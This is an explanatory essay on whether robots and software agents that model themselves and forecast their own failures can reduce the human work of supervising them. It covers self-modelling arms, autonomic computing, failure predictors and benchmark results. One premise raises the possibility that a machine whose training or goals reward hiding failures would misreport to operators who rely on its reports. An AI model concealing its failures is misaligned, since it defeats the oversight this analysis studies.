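# Whether machines that model themselves could reduce the work of supervising autonomous systems

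## The argument that machines should watch over themselves

In self-monitoring, a machine uses its own confidence or a model of itself to detect or forecast its failures. The machine holds and updates this self-model, which predicts the machine's body, behaviour or performance. Engineers have pursued self-monitoring since the early 2000s in robotics and in managing computer systems, and more recently in software agents built on language models. An outside monitor does a similar job, but it is a separate program or a person.

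Supporters of self-monitoring present it chiefly as a way to cope with a shortage of human attention. Factory robots, driverless cars and data centres need somebody to notice when they go wrong, and there may soon be more of them than people can look after. If a machine could foresee its own failures and call a person only when it needed one, a few people could look after many machines. Whether this would reduce human work, or only shift it to another place, time or person, depends on several steps that supporters tend to treat as one.

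### Why people cannot simply watch

Direct supervision, in which a person follows what a machine does and steps in when something goes wrong, suits one machine in one room. The most obvious obstacle to it is the number of machines. "There are going to be too many robots," the roboticist Hod Lipson told the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in *A Self-Aware Robot that Repairs Itself*, and he concluded that a society in which people have to take care of them is impossible.

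Complexity also makes human supervision harder. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Kephart and Chess, both researchers at IBM, expected computer systems to become too complex for even the most skilled specialists to install and maintain. They also worried that the demands on these systems would change and conflict too quickly for anyone to respond in time. Distance is another obstacle. Philippe Martin Wyder, who works with Lipson on robots that rebuild themselves from spare parts, expects the first uses to be in disaster recovery and space exploration, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so an operator on Earth learns that a robot has fallen only after it has happened.

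If machines can stop and call an operator, one person can supervise many of them, as long as each calls rarely. This helps much less with the problems of speed and distance. If a failure takes half a second, or the operator's answer takes ten minutes to arrive, calling helps only if the machine can stop safely and wait. Complexity is also a problem, because an operator who could not follow the system while it worked is unlikely to follow it better from an alert that arrives in the middle of a failure.

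### Lipson's case, and his warning

Lipson directs the Creative Machines Lab at Columbia University and has repeatedly argued for self-modelling robots in interviews and in his university's announcements. Scientific American's *Machine Self-awareness* quoted him in 2010, when he worked at Cornell University. The more complex the tasks people want machines to do, he said, "the more we need them to take care of themselves". He added that the less people can foresee problems, the more machines will have to adapt and make decisions on their own. The argument rests mainly on this second remark, because designers cannot program responses to failures they cannot foresee.

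Lipson uses "self-awareness" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. In *Curious About Consciousness?*, a 2019 interview in Quanta Magazine, he defined it as a system's ability to simulate itself. It comes in degrees, because a simulation can be more or less accurate and can extend a shorter or longer way into the future. He compared self-models with the models engineers write by hand, which he said become wrong as soon as a wheel falls off or a motor slows down. A robot with a self-model can notice such a change because its hand ends up somewhere the model did not predict. Lipson thought this valuable even before the robot had worked out how to compensate, and he wanted the detection to be reliable because people may trust their lives to driverless cars.

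By 2025 he was making the argument in terms of labour. "We humans cannot afford to constantly baby these robots," he said in Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*, referring to repairing broken parts and adjusting performance. He added that robots would have to learn to take care of themselves to become truly useful.

These statements make a good case that self-monitoring would be desirable, but they are much weaker evidence that it reduces supervision, because none of them compares the hours people spend supervising a robot with a self-model and one without. Columbia Engineering describes different savings. Engineers no longer have to build a simulator by hand, and a car factory might avoid halting production when a robot arm gets knocked out of line. Both could be very valuable without reducing the work of supervision.

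Lipson has also acknowledged the risks. In 2019 he and his doctoral student Robert Kwiatkowski presented a robot arm that had learned a model of itself from its own random movements. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) reported their view that self-awareness would make systems more resilient and adaptive "but also implies some loss of control". They called it a powerful technology that needed careful handling, but did not specify what kind of control they meant. They may have meant that engineers know less about a model that a robot learns and keeps revising than about one they write themselves. Lipson's later work gives this reading some support. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he described the neural network behind another self-modelling arm as a black box, and his team struggled with several visualisation techniques before they could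 see how the robot represented its own body.

### The same argument in computing

Computer engineers had made the case earlier, in nearly the same words. In October 2001, Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, called on the industry to make computers that could take care of themselves, as eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself* (2001) reported. He named the approach autonomic computing after the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

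Kephart and Chess turned the idea into a design in which each part of a computer system, such as a disk or a database, has an autonomic manager. This program monitors the part, analyses the readings, plans a change and carries it out, using stored knowledge at every step. The "self" in self-management is the manager and the part it manages together. A robot's self-model plays roughly the same role as the manager's stored knowledge.

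Their example is an accounting system that can be upgraded without anyone watching. The system installs five new modules, and minutes later its automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. It immediately goes back to the old version. A diagnostic program then uses the log files and the dependencies between modules to infer which of the three caused the fault. It sends a problem ticket to a software developer, who still has to debug the module.

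Kephart and Chess expected the change to come in stages. Software would first gather information for human administrators, later suggest actions, and eventually make the lower-level decisions itself. People would make fewer decisions, mostly about larger matters, but each decision would matter more. People would still have to set the goals, and Kephart and Chess warned that autonomic systems would "greatly magnify the consequences of any error" in those goals. Such errors would also be very hard to trace, because a goal affects the system's behaviour only indirectly.

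Two decades later, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) still called the goal elusive in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, a title they reused. They put language-model agents in charge of Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made up of many small services, and deliberately introduced faults. The agents reached the third of five levels of autonomy on the researchers' own scale. They detected problems and carried out specific instructions well enough, but needed to improve at finding and fixing root causes.

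### Two claims in one sentence

In a 2022 announcement, Columbia Engineering imagines a factory robot that detects that something is not moving right and can then "compensate or call for assistance". Kephart and Chess wrote a very similar sentence about software that matches its diagnosis against known patches and alerts a human programmer if there are none. Each sentence makes two claims that need different evidence.

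The self-repair claim is that the machine can fix a fault or work around it without human help, while the self-report claim is that it can alert someone when it needs help. Lipson has made the self-repair claim in its strong form, saying that people cannot be the ones to maintain future robots. The value of self-repair depends on how often the machine succeeds, but self-report can work even in a machine that fails often, provided its alerts identify the failures. A machine that fixes 60% of faults and correctly flags the other 40% may well be more useful to an operator than one that fixes 90% and does not flag the rest.

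In recent tests, language-model agents repaired some failures in online services. The agents are separate programs from the services they mend, so this is self-management in Kephart and Chess's sense of a manager paired with a managed part. In *SREGym* (2026), combinations of agent and model correctly diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of failures and mitigated between 40.4% and 78.5%. Agents did far worse in *SRE-Marathon* (2026), which tests them continuously on a changing system. Only one agent handled any fault from beginning to end, and it managed 1 fault in 57 with one underlying model and 2 in 59 with another. Agents there earned most of their points by connecting related alerts and locating the fault, and almost none by repairing it. When agents are so much better at finding faults than fixing them, self-report would be worth having even without self-repair. *SREGym* shows no such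 gap between diagnosis and repair. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of 20 realistic operations tasks, also leaves agents considerable room to improve.

Self-report is still needed even when success rates are high. The best combination in *InfraBench* (2026), which used the model Claude Fable 5, earned 89.2% of the available marks on average but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly. An operator who cannot tell which eight attempts fell short has to review all 36 to find them.

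### The argument as six premises

The conclusion is that self-monitoring lets fewer people supervise more machines. The self-report version of the argument reaches it by way of six premises.

1. **The machine can model itself.** The model also has to stay accurate as the body wears or the software changes.
2. **It can foresee failure in time.** To notice that an arm has bent is to detect damage that has already happened. A failure forecast is an estimate, made before the outcome is known, of the chance that the machine will fail. The roboticist Alan Winfield has argued for internal models on the ground that a robot could use them to try out an action before it acts.
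3. **It asks at the right moments.** A request for help is a stop or an alert by which the machine hands a decision to a person or to another system. The machine can err in two directions. A false alarm is a request where it would have succeeded alone, and a silent failure is one that it neither forecast nor reported.
4. **People respond well.** Somebody has to be free, understand the situation and choose correctly, possibly after hours in which nothing happened.
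5. **Total work falls.** The hours saved on watching must exceed the hours that the new arrangement adds.
6. **The machine's reports can be relied on.** They must stay accurate under new conditions, and where a machine's training or goals give it a reason to hide a failure.

A strong premise does not make up for a weak one. Excellent forecasts achieve little if they reach an operator who already has forty other alerts to deal with. Lipson's own experiments bear mainly on the first premise. The last premise affects all the others, because an operator who has stopped watching the machine relies largely on its own reports to know how it is doing.

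### What counts as supervision

"Supervision" suggests a person in front of a screen, and a machine that monitors itself may indeed empty that chair. But the supervision burden is all the human work that a system requires, and it has five parts:

- watching the machine while it runs;
- answering its requests for help;
- repairing it, and whatever it has damaged;
- reviewing its results afterwards;
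- checking the monitor itself, that is, testing whether its forecasts and alerts are any good.

Self-monitoring is meant to reduce the time people spend watching a machine, but it also requires them to answer the machine's requests and check the monitor itself. Its effect on repair work depends on whether it catches faults early. People can spend less time reviewing results only to the extent that they trust the machine's account of which ones are sound.

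Whether self-monitoring saves work can depend on how often the robots call for help, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. If two people watch ten robots through an eight-hour shift, they do 16 hours of work. If self-monitoring makes the watching unnecessary, but each robot calls for help three times an hour and each call takes four minutes, the shift's 240 calls take 960 minutes, which is also 16 hours, so no time is saved. At one call an hour, the calls would take a little over five hours, a large saving before counting the time spent on reviewing and checking.

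Checking is the easiest part to leave out, since engineers rather than operators often do it, before the machine goes into service. It may also be the hardest part. Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, and suggested running new components alongside older ones that people already trusted. A learned self-model presumably makes checking harder still, because engineers cannot simply read through it.

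### Ten tasks: discrimination and calibration

Two easily confused measures describe how good a machine's confidence estimates are. In another example with invented figures, a machine attempts ten tasks and states beforehand how likely it is to succeed at each.

| Task | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | success |
| 2 | 96% | success |
| 3 | 94% | success |
| 4 | 92% | failure |
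| 5 | 90% | success |
| 6 | 85% | success |
| 7 | 80% | failure |
| 8 | 75% | failure |
| 9 | 70% | success |
| 10 | 65% | failure |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Researchers usually report it as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Tasks 1, 2 and 3 each rank above all four failures, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. Tasks 5 and 6 each rank above three failures, which adds 6, and task 9 ranks above only task 10, which adds 1. The total is 19 of 24 pairs, an AUROC of about 0.79.

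Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the machine succeeds at that confidence. With so few tasks one has to group them. On the first five the machine's average confidence was 94% and it succeeded at four, or 80%. On the last five its average confidence was 75% and it succeeded at two, or 40%. It is overconfident throughout, and most of all where it is weakest. (In groups this small a single outcome moves the success rate by 20 points, so a real test needs many more tasks.)

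Suppose an operator tells this machine to ask for help whenever it estimates its chance of success at below 70%. It asks only at task 10, and fails silently at tasks 4, 7 and 8. If the operator raises the limit to 90%, the machine asks at tasks 6 to 10, which catches three of the four failures but adds two false alarms. The machine's ranking of the tasks was already good enough for this, but its overconfident estimates kept tasks 6 to 9 from falling below the 70% limit.

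Poor calibration can therefore often be corrected. An engineer with a record of past tasks can convert each stated figure into a more realistic one, and the AUROC stays the same as long as the order of the tasks does. This correction cannot fix poor discrimination. A machine that stated 60% for all ten of these tasks would be perfectly calibrated, because it succeeded at six. But all 24 pairs would be ties, and each tie counts as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5. The operator could expect about four failures but would not know which tasks to check.

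## How a robot learns a model of its own body and notices damage

Since 2006, Lipson and his colleagues, first at Cornell and later at Columbia, have built robots that learn models of their own bodies. The robot notices damage when its body ends up far from where the model predicted. The experiments show fairly convincingly that this works for simple bodies. It is harder to tell whether it saves anyone work, partly because the researchers measured other things.

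### From random movements to a self-model

Engineers usually write a robot's model by hand, using drawings of its parts and equations for its joints. The arm that Kwiatkowski and Lipson presented in 2019 had four joints and started without any description of its own shape. The method has six steps:

1. The arm makes random movements, which Lipson compares to a baby's babbling. According to Evarts, it made about 1,000 of them, each with 100 recorded points.
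2. A computer records each motor command together with the resulting position of the arm's tip.
3. A neural network learns the map from command to position. Its first guesses are poor, and it adjusts itself until its predictions fit the recordings.
4. To carry out a task, the robot plans inside this map. It tries possible commands on the model and picks the ones that should bring the tip to the right place.
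5. After a movement, the robot compares the predicted position with the observed one.
6. If the two no longer match, the robot makes new random movements and updates the model.

After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the real arm to within about 4 cm, which is a large error for an arm that has to pick up small objects. The arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, but 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model alone.

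The model describes the arm rather than a particular task, so the robot also used it to write with a marker. After damage, a robot that has corrected its self-model once can use the corrected version for everything it does.

### The damage test in numbers

To simulate damage, Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced one part of the arm with a deformed, 3D-printed one that lengthened the arm and changed the angle of its gripper. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that the intact arm should end up within 4 cm of where the model predicts, but the deformed arm was 16 cm away.

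A gap that large is easy to notice, but smaller damage is harder to detect. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm at 8 cm (an invented figure). If a slight bend moves the tip by 3 cm and the arm would otherwise miss by its usual 4 cm, the total error is at most 7 cm, and the alarm stays silent. Lowering the limit to 5 cm would catch some of these bends, but it would also cause false alarms if the healthy arm occasionally misses by more than 5 cm. A more accurate self-model therefore allows a lower limit, which detects smaller damage. To choose the limit well, an engineer would need to know how a healthy arm's errors vary over weeks of use, which the published accounts of the 2019 arm do not include.

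The size of the error also does not show its cause, because a heavy load, an obstacle or a slipped camera could each produce the same 16 cm error.

Relearning took about a tenth as much babbling as the original learning, because the deformed arm started from the intact arm's model and only had to correct it. Lipson put the original babbling at "30-odd hours", so relearning would take roughly three. The arm then went back to its task with little loss of performance. A production line would still have to do without the arm while it relearned.

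Self-modelling is only one way to recover from damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts it with control adaptation, in which a robot looks for working movements without first modelling its body. Control adaptation often assumes that the damaged robot still resembles the simulation engineers made before the damage. Self-modelling needs a lot of data but can cope with much larger changes.

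### Four robots, 2006 to 2025

The robots in the series differ mainly in what they sense and how much of the body they model.

| Robot | Joints | What the model has to match | Data for the first model | Simulated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, 2006 | 8 | tilt of the body | 16 movements | lower part of one leg removed |
| Arm, 2019 | 4 | position of the tip | about 1,000 movements | deformed part |
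| Arm, 2022 | 4 | whole body in 3D, from five depth cameras | 7,888 poses | disconnected motor; added plastic stick |
| Arm, 2025 | 4 | outline of the body, from one ordinary camera | 12,000 images, including 2,000 for testing | bent link |

The 2006 robot needed only 16 movements because its designers, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson, gave it more to start with. It had a list of its parts and a physics simulator, but no information about how the parts fitted together. Its program kept 15 candidate models of the body and adjusted them to explain the tilt readings so far. It then searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most, and the robot performed that movement next. Bongard told Scientific American that keeping the number of movements low matters because a damaged planetary rover cannot try hundreds of thousands of them, since it might damage itself further or fall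 off a cliff.

Choosing movements this way helped, but the program still found the correct arrangement of limbs in only 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 or 8 when the movements were random. After the researchers removed the lower part of a leg, 9.7 cm of it remained. The program's estimate of that length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm when the movements were random. The task after damage was easier than it sounds because the program began with the best model from the earlier runs and could change only the lengths of the limbs, not their arrangement. Still, the new model was good enough for the robot to work out a different gait and keep moving forward.

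*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021; published in *Science Robotics* in 2022) extended self-modeling from the tip of an arm to its whole body. The paper's network estimates how far a given point in space would be from the arm's surface at a given set of joint angles. A planning program can use these estimates for many points on an obstacle to check whether any part of the arm would hit it.

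The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. Columbia Engineering said that the robot finished learning after about three hours, but the paper's figures suggest it took much longer. Recording 7,888 poses at around 8 seconds each would take about 17.5 hours, and the researchers said training took about a day on one graphics processor.

Chen and colleagues then tested the planner on 100 simulated tasks in which the arm had to touch a sphere while avoiding a block. The planner produced 95 paths that the model rated free of collisions. Of these, 92 succeeded and three failed without any warning from the model. A failure rate of about 3% may be acceptable for this task in a laboratory, but not for an arm that works next to people.

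This arm could also narrow down what had gone wrong. In one test, the researchers unplugged a motor so that its joint stayed at 90°. The program searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape the cameras recorded, then compared them with the angles it had commanded. One joint came out at around 90° whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. In the other test, the researchers attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. The inferred angles matched the commands, which indicated that the body had changed shape. The program needed only one 3D observation to make this diagnosis, but it had only two kinds of change to choose between, and the researchers left cases where both happen at once for future work.

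Recovery took 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training. If each new example took as long to record as the original ones, recording would add nearly seven minutes, so the arm would be out of use for about 15 minutes.

### One camera and a plain background

Five calibrated depth cameras are awkward to install around a working robot. Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced them with one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Their model predicts the camera's image from the arm's joint angles. During training, a program compares this prediction with the arm's real silhouette, pixel by pixel, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

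For the damage test, the researchers fitted the arm with a bent link. The model still predicted a straight arm, which visibly differed from the camera image. After they retrained it on sets ranging from 10 to 10,000 new images, its predictions matched the bent arm.

The arm was black and blue and stood in front of a clean, uniform background, so that a program could pick it out by colour. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), who worked at a different university, tested how much this mattered. They reproduced the original results with the published code and data, then degraded the images. Blur and two kinds of image noise raised the error three- to fivefold. With these errors, the self-model is probably less accurate than looking up the most similar pose in the training data.

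Cluttered backgrounds were a bigger problem. Rezvani and colleagues measured how well the program's outline of the robot overlapped with the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In front of leaves, pigeons or ordinary laboratory clutter, the colour method scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a network that learned to recognise the robot scored about 0.7. Filters suited to each kind of noise also reduced the error almost to its original level, so engineers can solve these problems.

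A damage detector that compares predicted images with observed ones may well react to a dirty lens as it would to a bent arm. A person would then have to investigate a false alarm, or the robot would start relearning its model from bad images.

### Does the benefit grow with the number of joints?

Lipson expects machines to need self-care more as their tasks become more complex, but most of the robots in these experiments are very simple. In Scientific American's *Automaton, Know Thyself*, Bongard said it is relatively easy to model a robot with eight or a dozen moving parts, but asked whether a larger one could still make a good model of itself. Lipson has said that modeling a robot with four joints was "within reach", but that a humanoid with 800 might have been too complicated for the AI of 2019. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*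 (2022), a later paper from the lab, describes a robot with 12 joints that learned to predict its own motion from a single camera on its body.

Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, tried to measure how the value of a self-model changes with a robot's complexity. They trained each of six simulated robots, which had different numbers of joints, in two ways, using 1,000 data points each time. In the first, a learning program used the data directly to work out how to move. In the second, the program first built a self-model from the data and then practised inside it. The second method's advantage, measured as a percentage of the first method's performance, rose with the number of joints. The number of joints accounted for 90% of the variation in this advantage (R² = 0.90).

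This is encouraging, but the correlation rests on only six robots. Percentage improvements also become very large when the comparison method barely works. On a real robot with 12 joints, Kwiatkowski and colleagues reported an improvement of 3,000%, but the robot without a self-model never managed to walk. The advantage is also relative, so it could grow even if self-models became less accurate with every added joint, as long as direct learning got worse faster. The result therefore does not really answer Bongard's question.

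These experiments also have little bearing on supervision. They measured how well robots learned to move from limited data, and did not test whether more complex robots notice damage better or need less human attention.

### Noticing damage is not foreseeing it

In all four damage tests, the robot could notice the change only after it had happened. A planner can use the self-model to predict a collision with a known obstacle, but these predictions assume that the body still matches the model, and they do not estimate when a motor will fail. Estimating beforehand whether a task will go wrong requires other methods, which engineers have developed for robots and vehicles.

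Detecting damage late can still be valuable. If a welding robot detects on its first bad movement that its arm has bent, it may spoil one car door instead of several hundred. Minor damage can also be an early sign of something worse. Lipson's team applied the idea to a model bridge, with sensors that recorded vibrations across its frame. He told Scientific American that, in simulations, the system could identify weakened joints much sooner than traditional engineering methods. He described this as enough to "turn on a red light", and that warning is the only benefit, since a bridge cannot repair itself.

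Damage also makes a robot's other predictions less reliable until it has updated its model. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026) measured this on 100 damaged four-legged robots (Unitree Go2) and 100 damaged humanoids (Unitree H1). Models from before the damage were little better than guessing at ranking attempts to cross hazardous terrain by how likely they were to succeed, with an AUROC of 0.60 for the Go2 and 0.61 for the H1. An average over many robots did better. A robot that detects damage should therefore probably stop relying on its own forecasts temporarily.

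Cautious planners can also leave work undone. In a test on 80 Go2 robots with more severe damage, planners with a safeguard chose impassable routes on fewer than 5% of missions on average, but they turned down between 44.8% and 60.5% of missions. A person or another robot has to do any of that work that is still needed.

### Models of limbs that did not exist

A self-model can also be wrong when nothing has broken. Lipson told Scientific American that the four-legged robot "spontaneously developed 'phantom limb' syndrome", meaning that its model included arms and legs the robot did not have.

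The 2006 robot had no camera, and its program scored the candidate models only by how well they matched the measured tilt of the body. Two different bodies can tilt in much the same way, so a wrong model can fit the readings well. Even with the best method, 17 of the 30 runs ended with the wrong arrangement of limbs.

The program could not directly measure whether a run had gone well, but it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed with each other. Across the 30 runs, more disagreement tended to go with a larger true error, though the rank correlation was moderate (0.425, where 1 would be a perfect match). An operator who used the candidates' agreement as a confidence score would get some useful information but would still miss some faulty models, because candidates can agree with each other and all be wrong.

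A person can also inspect the model. Chen and colleagues could draw their arm's self-model in about 2.4 seconds and compare it with the real arm. According to Columbia Engineering, this picture helped people prepare for what the robot would do, for example when the model showed the arm as shorter than it was. This is an advantage over a model that nobody can inspect, but a person has to do the inspecting, which adds to the work of checking the monitor.

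### No one measured the human time saved

In these experiments, the researchers measured prediction error, the amount of data, computing time and success at tasks, but did not report how much human time a self-model saved. They also did not report how often their damage detectors raised false alarms or missed real damage over a long period of normal use. Without those rates, one cannot estimate how many calls an operator would receive.

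Chen and colleagues come closest to a claim about labour when they point out that a message such as "the second joint motor is broken" could replace a series of inspections by an expert. This is plausible, and it would shorten repairs even if the robot could not fix anything itself. But they did not time an expert doing the same diagnosis, and their program only had to tell a broken motor from a changed shape.

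The experiments also needed human work. Chen and colleagues had to set up and calibrate five cameras. Hu and colleagues needed only one, but they also needed a plain background and an arm in colours that a program could pick out. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used a motion-capture system to track the position of the 12-joint robot, and reset it after every episode of 100 steps.

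## How robots and vehicles forecast their own failures

A robot can forecast its own failures in two main ways. It can simulate its possible actions and reject those that end badly, or it can use a predictor that engineers have trained on the robot's past successes and failures.

### Trying out actions in simulation

Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, proposed a robot that carries a simulator of itself and its surroundings. This is broader than the self-model of the four-legged robot from 2006, which covered only the robot's body. Winfield's simulator also includes walls, holes and moving people. It works in a loop:

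1. A tracking program measures where the robot and nearby objects are, and how fast the moving ones are going, and loads this into the simulator.
2. The simulator runs one possible next action for a fixed time, using a copy of the real robot's control program.
3. It resets and runs another action, until it has tried them all.
4. A program called the consequence evaluator applies rules to the results, for example that every collision is unsafe.
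5. The evaluator passes the safe actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which picks the one that best serves the task.

In Winfield's example, a robot approaches a hole with a wall on its left.

| Possible action | Distance moved | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | hits the wall |
| Straight ahead | 10 cm | falls into the hole |
| Ahead right | 20 cm | no collision |
| Stand still | 0 cm | no collision |

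The evaluator passes the last two actions to the controller, which moves the robot right because standing still brings it no closer to its goal. If every action is unsafe, the evaluator can score each one's danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and offer the least dangerous. An operator might prefer the robot to stop and ask at that point, but the design does not include a request for help.

Winfield argued that safe autonomous robots "may not be achievable at all without mechanisms for self-awareness", and proposed the internal model as one such mechanism. Engineers usually make a robot safe by listing every hazard in advance, which is very hard for a place full of people. A robot that simulates hazards as it meets them could avoid some that its designers never considered, as long as its sensors detect them. This is a good reason to build internal models, but it does not show that other methods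 would fail. Winfield's chapter also describes a design, not tests of a finished robot.

Simulation speed is a serious obstacle. Winfield cited a simulator for a complex humanoid that ran at about a quarter of real time on a workstation, so simulating one second of each of four actions would take 16 seconds. A less detailed simulator would run faster but predict less accurately. Engineers also have to decide how far ahead to simulate, because a short simulation may end before the robot reaches the hazard and a long one keeps the robot waiting.

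Adding a simulator can make a robot less safe if the evaluator makes two kinds of error at once, although Winfield suggested that it cannot. If the evaluator's only error is to reject a safe action, the robot is merely more cautious than it needs to be. If its only error is to accept an unsafe one, the robot does what it would have done without the simulator. But if the tracking program misses a hole ahead and also wrongly places an obstacle on the right, the evaluator rejects the right turn and accepts going straight. The robot then falls into the hole, even if its controller would have turned right without the simulator.

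Engineers can avoid the delay by running the simulations beforehand. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) used simulated trials to learn how likely a stack of cubes is to hold, given how the robot places them. When the predicted chance of success is too low, a program searches for the closest alternative that should work, and the robot corrects its action. This reduced errors by 97% when the robot stacked one cube and by about 75% when it stacked three. Three cubes are harder because a slightly off-centre first cube may cause no trouble until the robot adds the third.

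### Learning from past successes and failures

To train a predictor, engineers record what happens as the robot attempts many tasks. They choose the predictor's inputs, which can be camera images, the robot's planned movements, or the internal activity of the neural network that controls the robot. They also choose the labels, which are the results the predictor learns to predict. The easiest label to collect is whether the whole attempt succeeded. The predictor usually outputs a number, updated throughout the attempt, that rises as failure becomes more likely.

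How engineers label failed attempts affects how early a predictor can warn. If they label every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, the predictor can learn early signs of trouble, but many of those moments come before anything has gone wrong. If they label only the last two seconds, the labels are more accurate, but the predictor can't learn earlier signs from them.

### A drone that predicted failures of its vision

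*Introspective Perception* (Daftry, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) describes an early predictor of this kind, built for a drone that flew through dense forest. The drone estimated its distance from the trees with a single forward-facing camera. A planning program then compared 78 paths, each 5 metres long, and chose one that looked clear. If the distance estimates were wrong, the program could choose a path into a tree.

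The predictor took the camera images and the motion between them as input. To make the labels, the researchers added a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two images, and treated its results as the truth. The label for each image was the share of paths that the single-camera system had correctly classified as clear or blocked. They collected 60,000 images this way without labeling any by hand.

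The output was a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score meant the vision system was less reliable. When the score passed 0.5, the drone stopped following its planned path and made emergency manoeuvres for three seconds to avoid a crash and get better images. It moved in several directions without rotating, because sudden rotation and badly exposed images were known weaknesses of its vision. In flight, the predictor raised alerts for overexposed images, fast rotation and open ground, which was a new kind of scene.

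With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to prevent a crash, significantly farther than without it. The difference was larger where the trees were denser. Distance per intervention reflects the work of supervision better than anything Lipson's team measured. But the drone flew at 1.5 metres per second, so 1,000 metres took about 11 minutes, and a pilot who has to prevent a crash that often, without a warning, still has to watch the whole flight.

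Daftry and colleagues also tried predicting failures from the vision system's own uncertainty about its distance estimates, but this worked less well. For the least accurate of the three vision methods they tested, it was only slightly better than chance. An unreliable system's measure of its own uncertainty can apparently be just as unreliable, so a predictor that learns from the system's record may be a better choice.

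### Robot arms and unfamiliar tasks

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), these models succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of unfamiliar ones. Operators therefore need failure forecasts most on unfamiliar tasks, for which nobody has recorded any failures.

The SAFE detector looks for signs of failure in the model's internal activity. When one model failed at different tasks, its activity fell into the same region, which suggested that a detector could learn signs of failure that apply to many tasks. The researchers trained two versions, labeling each attempt only as a success or a failure. Their average AUROCs across several models in simulation were 0.82 and 0.81 on tasks from the training set, and 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks. Measures based only on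 the models' output probabilities were close to guessing on the training tasks, with average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.56.

A detector can score well on this measure and still warn late. In one of SAFE's examples, the activity entered the failure region when the robot dropped a pot, so the detector recognised a failure that had already begun. *ActProbe* (2026) instead uses the robot's planned movements to raise alerts before a failure is visible, and reports a 9.0% improvement in AUROC for early detection on unseen tasks.

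Other detectors combine different kinds of evidence. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a signal that detects failures early with another that is more accurate, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, which engineers can build from successful attempts and a description of the task. Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, and uses a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines the two main approaches by detecting signs of failure in the current scene and forecasting what the robot's proposed action will lead to.

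### Judgment-in-the-Loop

In *Calibrating World Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained robots to estimate their chance of success and hand difficult moments to a stronger model, a method they call Judgment-in-the-Loop. The robot's own model plans movement in short bursts. Before each burst, a small added component reads the model's internal activity and estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed. The estimate takes 1.6 milliseconds and does not change the movement.

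The only training signal is whether each attempt succeeded. This is known only at the end, so it does not show which burst went wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also trained each estimate to agree with later estimates from the same attempt, which are made closer to the outcome. A predictor that learns from its own estimates can reinforce its own errors, so they split the training scenes into two halves and took each half's targets from a predictor trained only on the other half.

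The split reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 8.7 to 3.1 percentage points. SAFE's gap in the same test was 16.4 points, though engineers can often correct poor calibration afterwards. When Li and colleagues set each detector to raise false alarms on 15% of successful attempts, theirs missed 13.8% of failures and SAFE missed 33.6%.

When the estimate falls too low, an agent built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra takes over until the estimate recovers. Handing over 30% of the bursts raised one robot model's success rate from 39.8% to 74.5% in simulation, and from 44% to 82% on a real arm. In simulation, using the estimates to choose which bursts to hand over prevented 57.6% of the failures, compared with 16.3% when the same share was chosen at random. When the agent handled every burst, it succeeded 88.4% of the time but took 94.6 seconds per attempt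 instead of 31.4.

The helper in these experiments was another machine, so the results do not show how much work a person would save. A simulated attempt normally has about 24 bursts, so a person who had to take over 30% of them would handle about seven per attempt, which is hardly less work than watching. Even with the agent's help, the real arm failed in 27 of 150 trials, and somebody has to find and deal with those failures.

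The handovers can also reduce the need for later ones. Li and colleagues trained a second version of the robot's model on the agent's successful interventions and let the robot switch to it when confidence was low. Without any calls to the agent, the robot's success rate was 63.4% in simulation and 68.7% on the real arm.

### Recognising a hard scene

A detector can score well by recognising difficult conditions, even if it cannot tell which attempts will fail under them. In Li and colleagues' main simulation, the robot's model succeeded in about 78% of attempts in ordinary scenes but only 2% in scenes with randomised conditions. If half the attempts were of each kind, which fits the published totals, an alarm that went off in every randomised scene and nowhere else would have caught about 82% of failures and raised false alarms on about 2% of successes. Judgment-in-the-Loop caught 86% of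 failures, with its false-alarm rate set at 15%.

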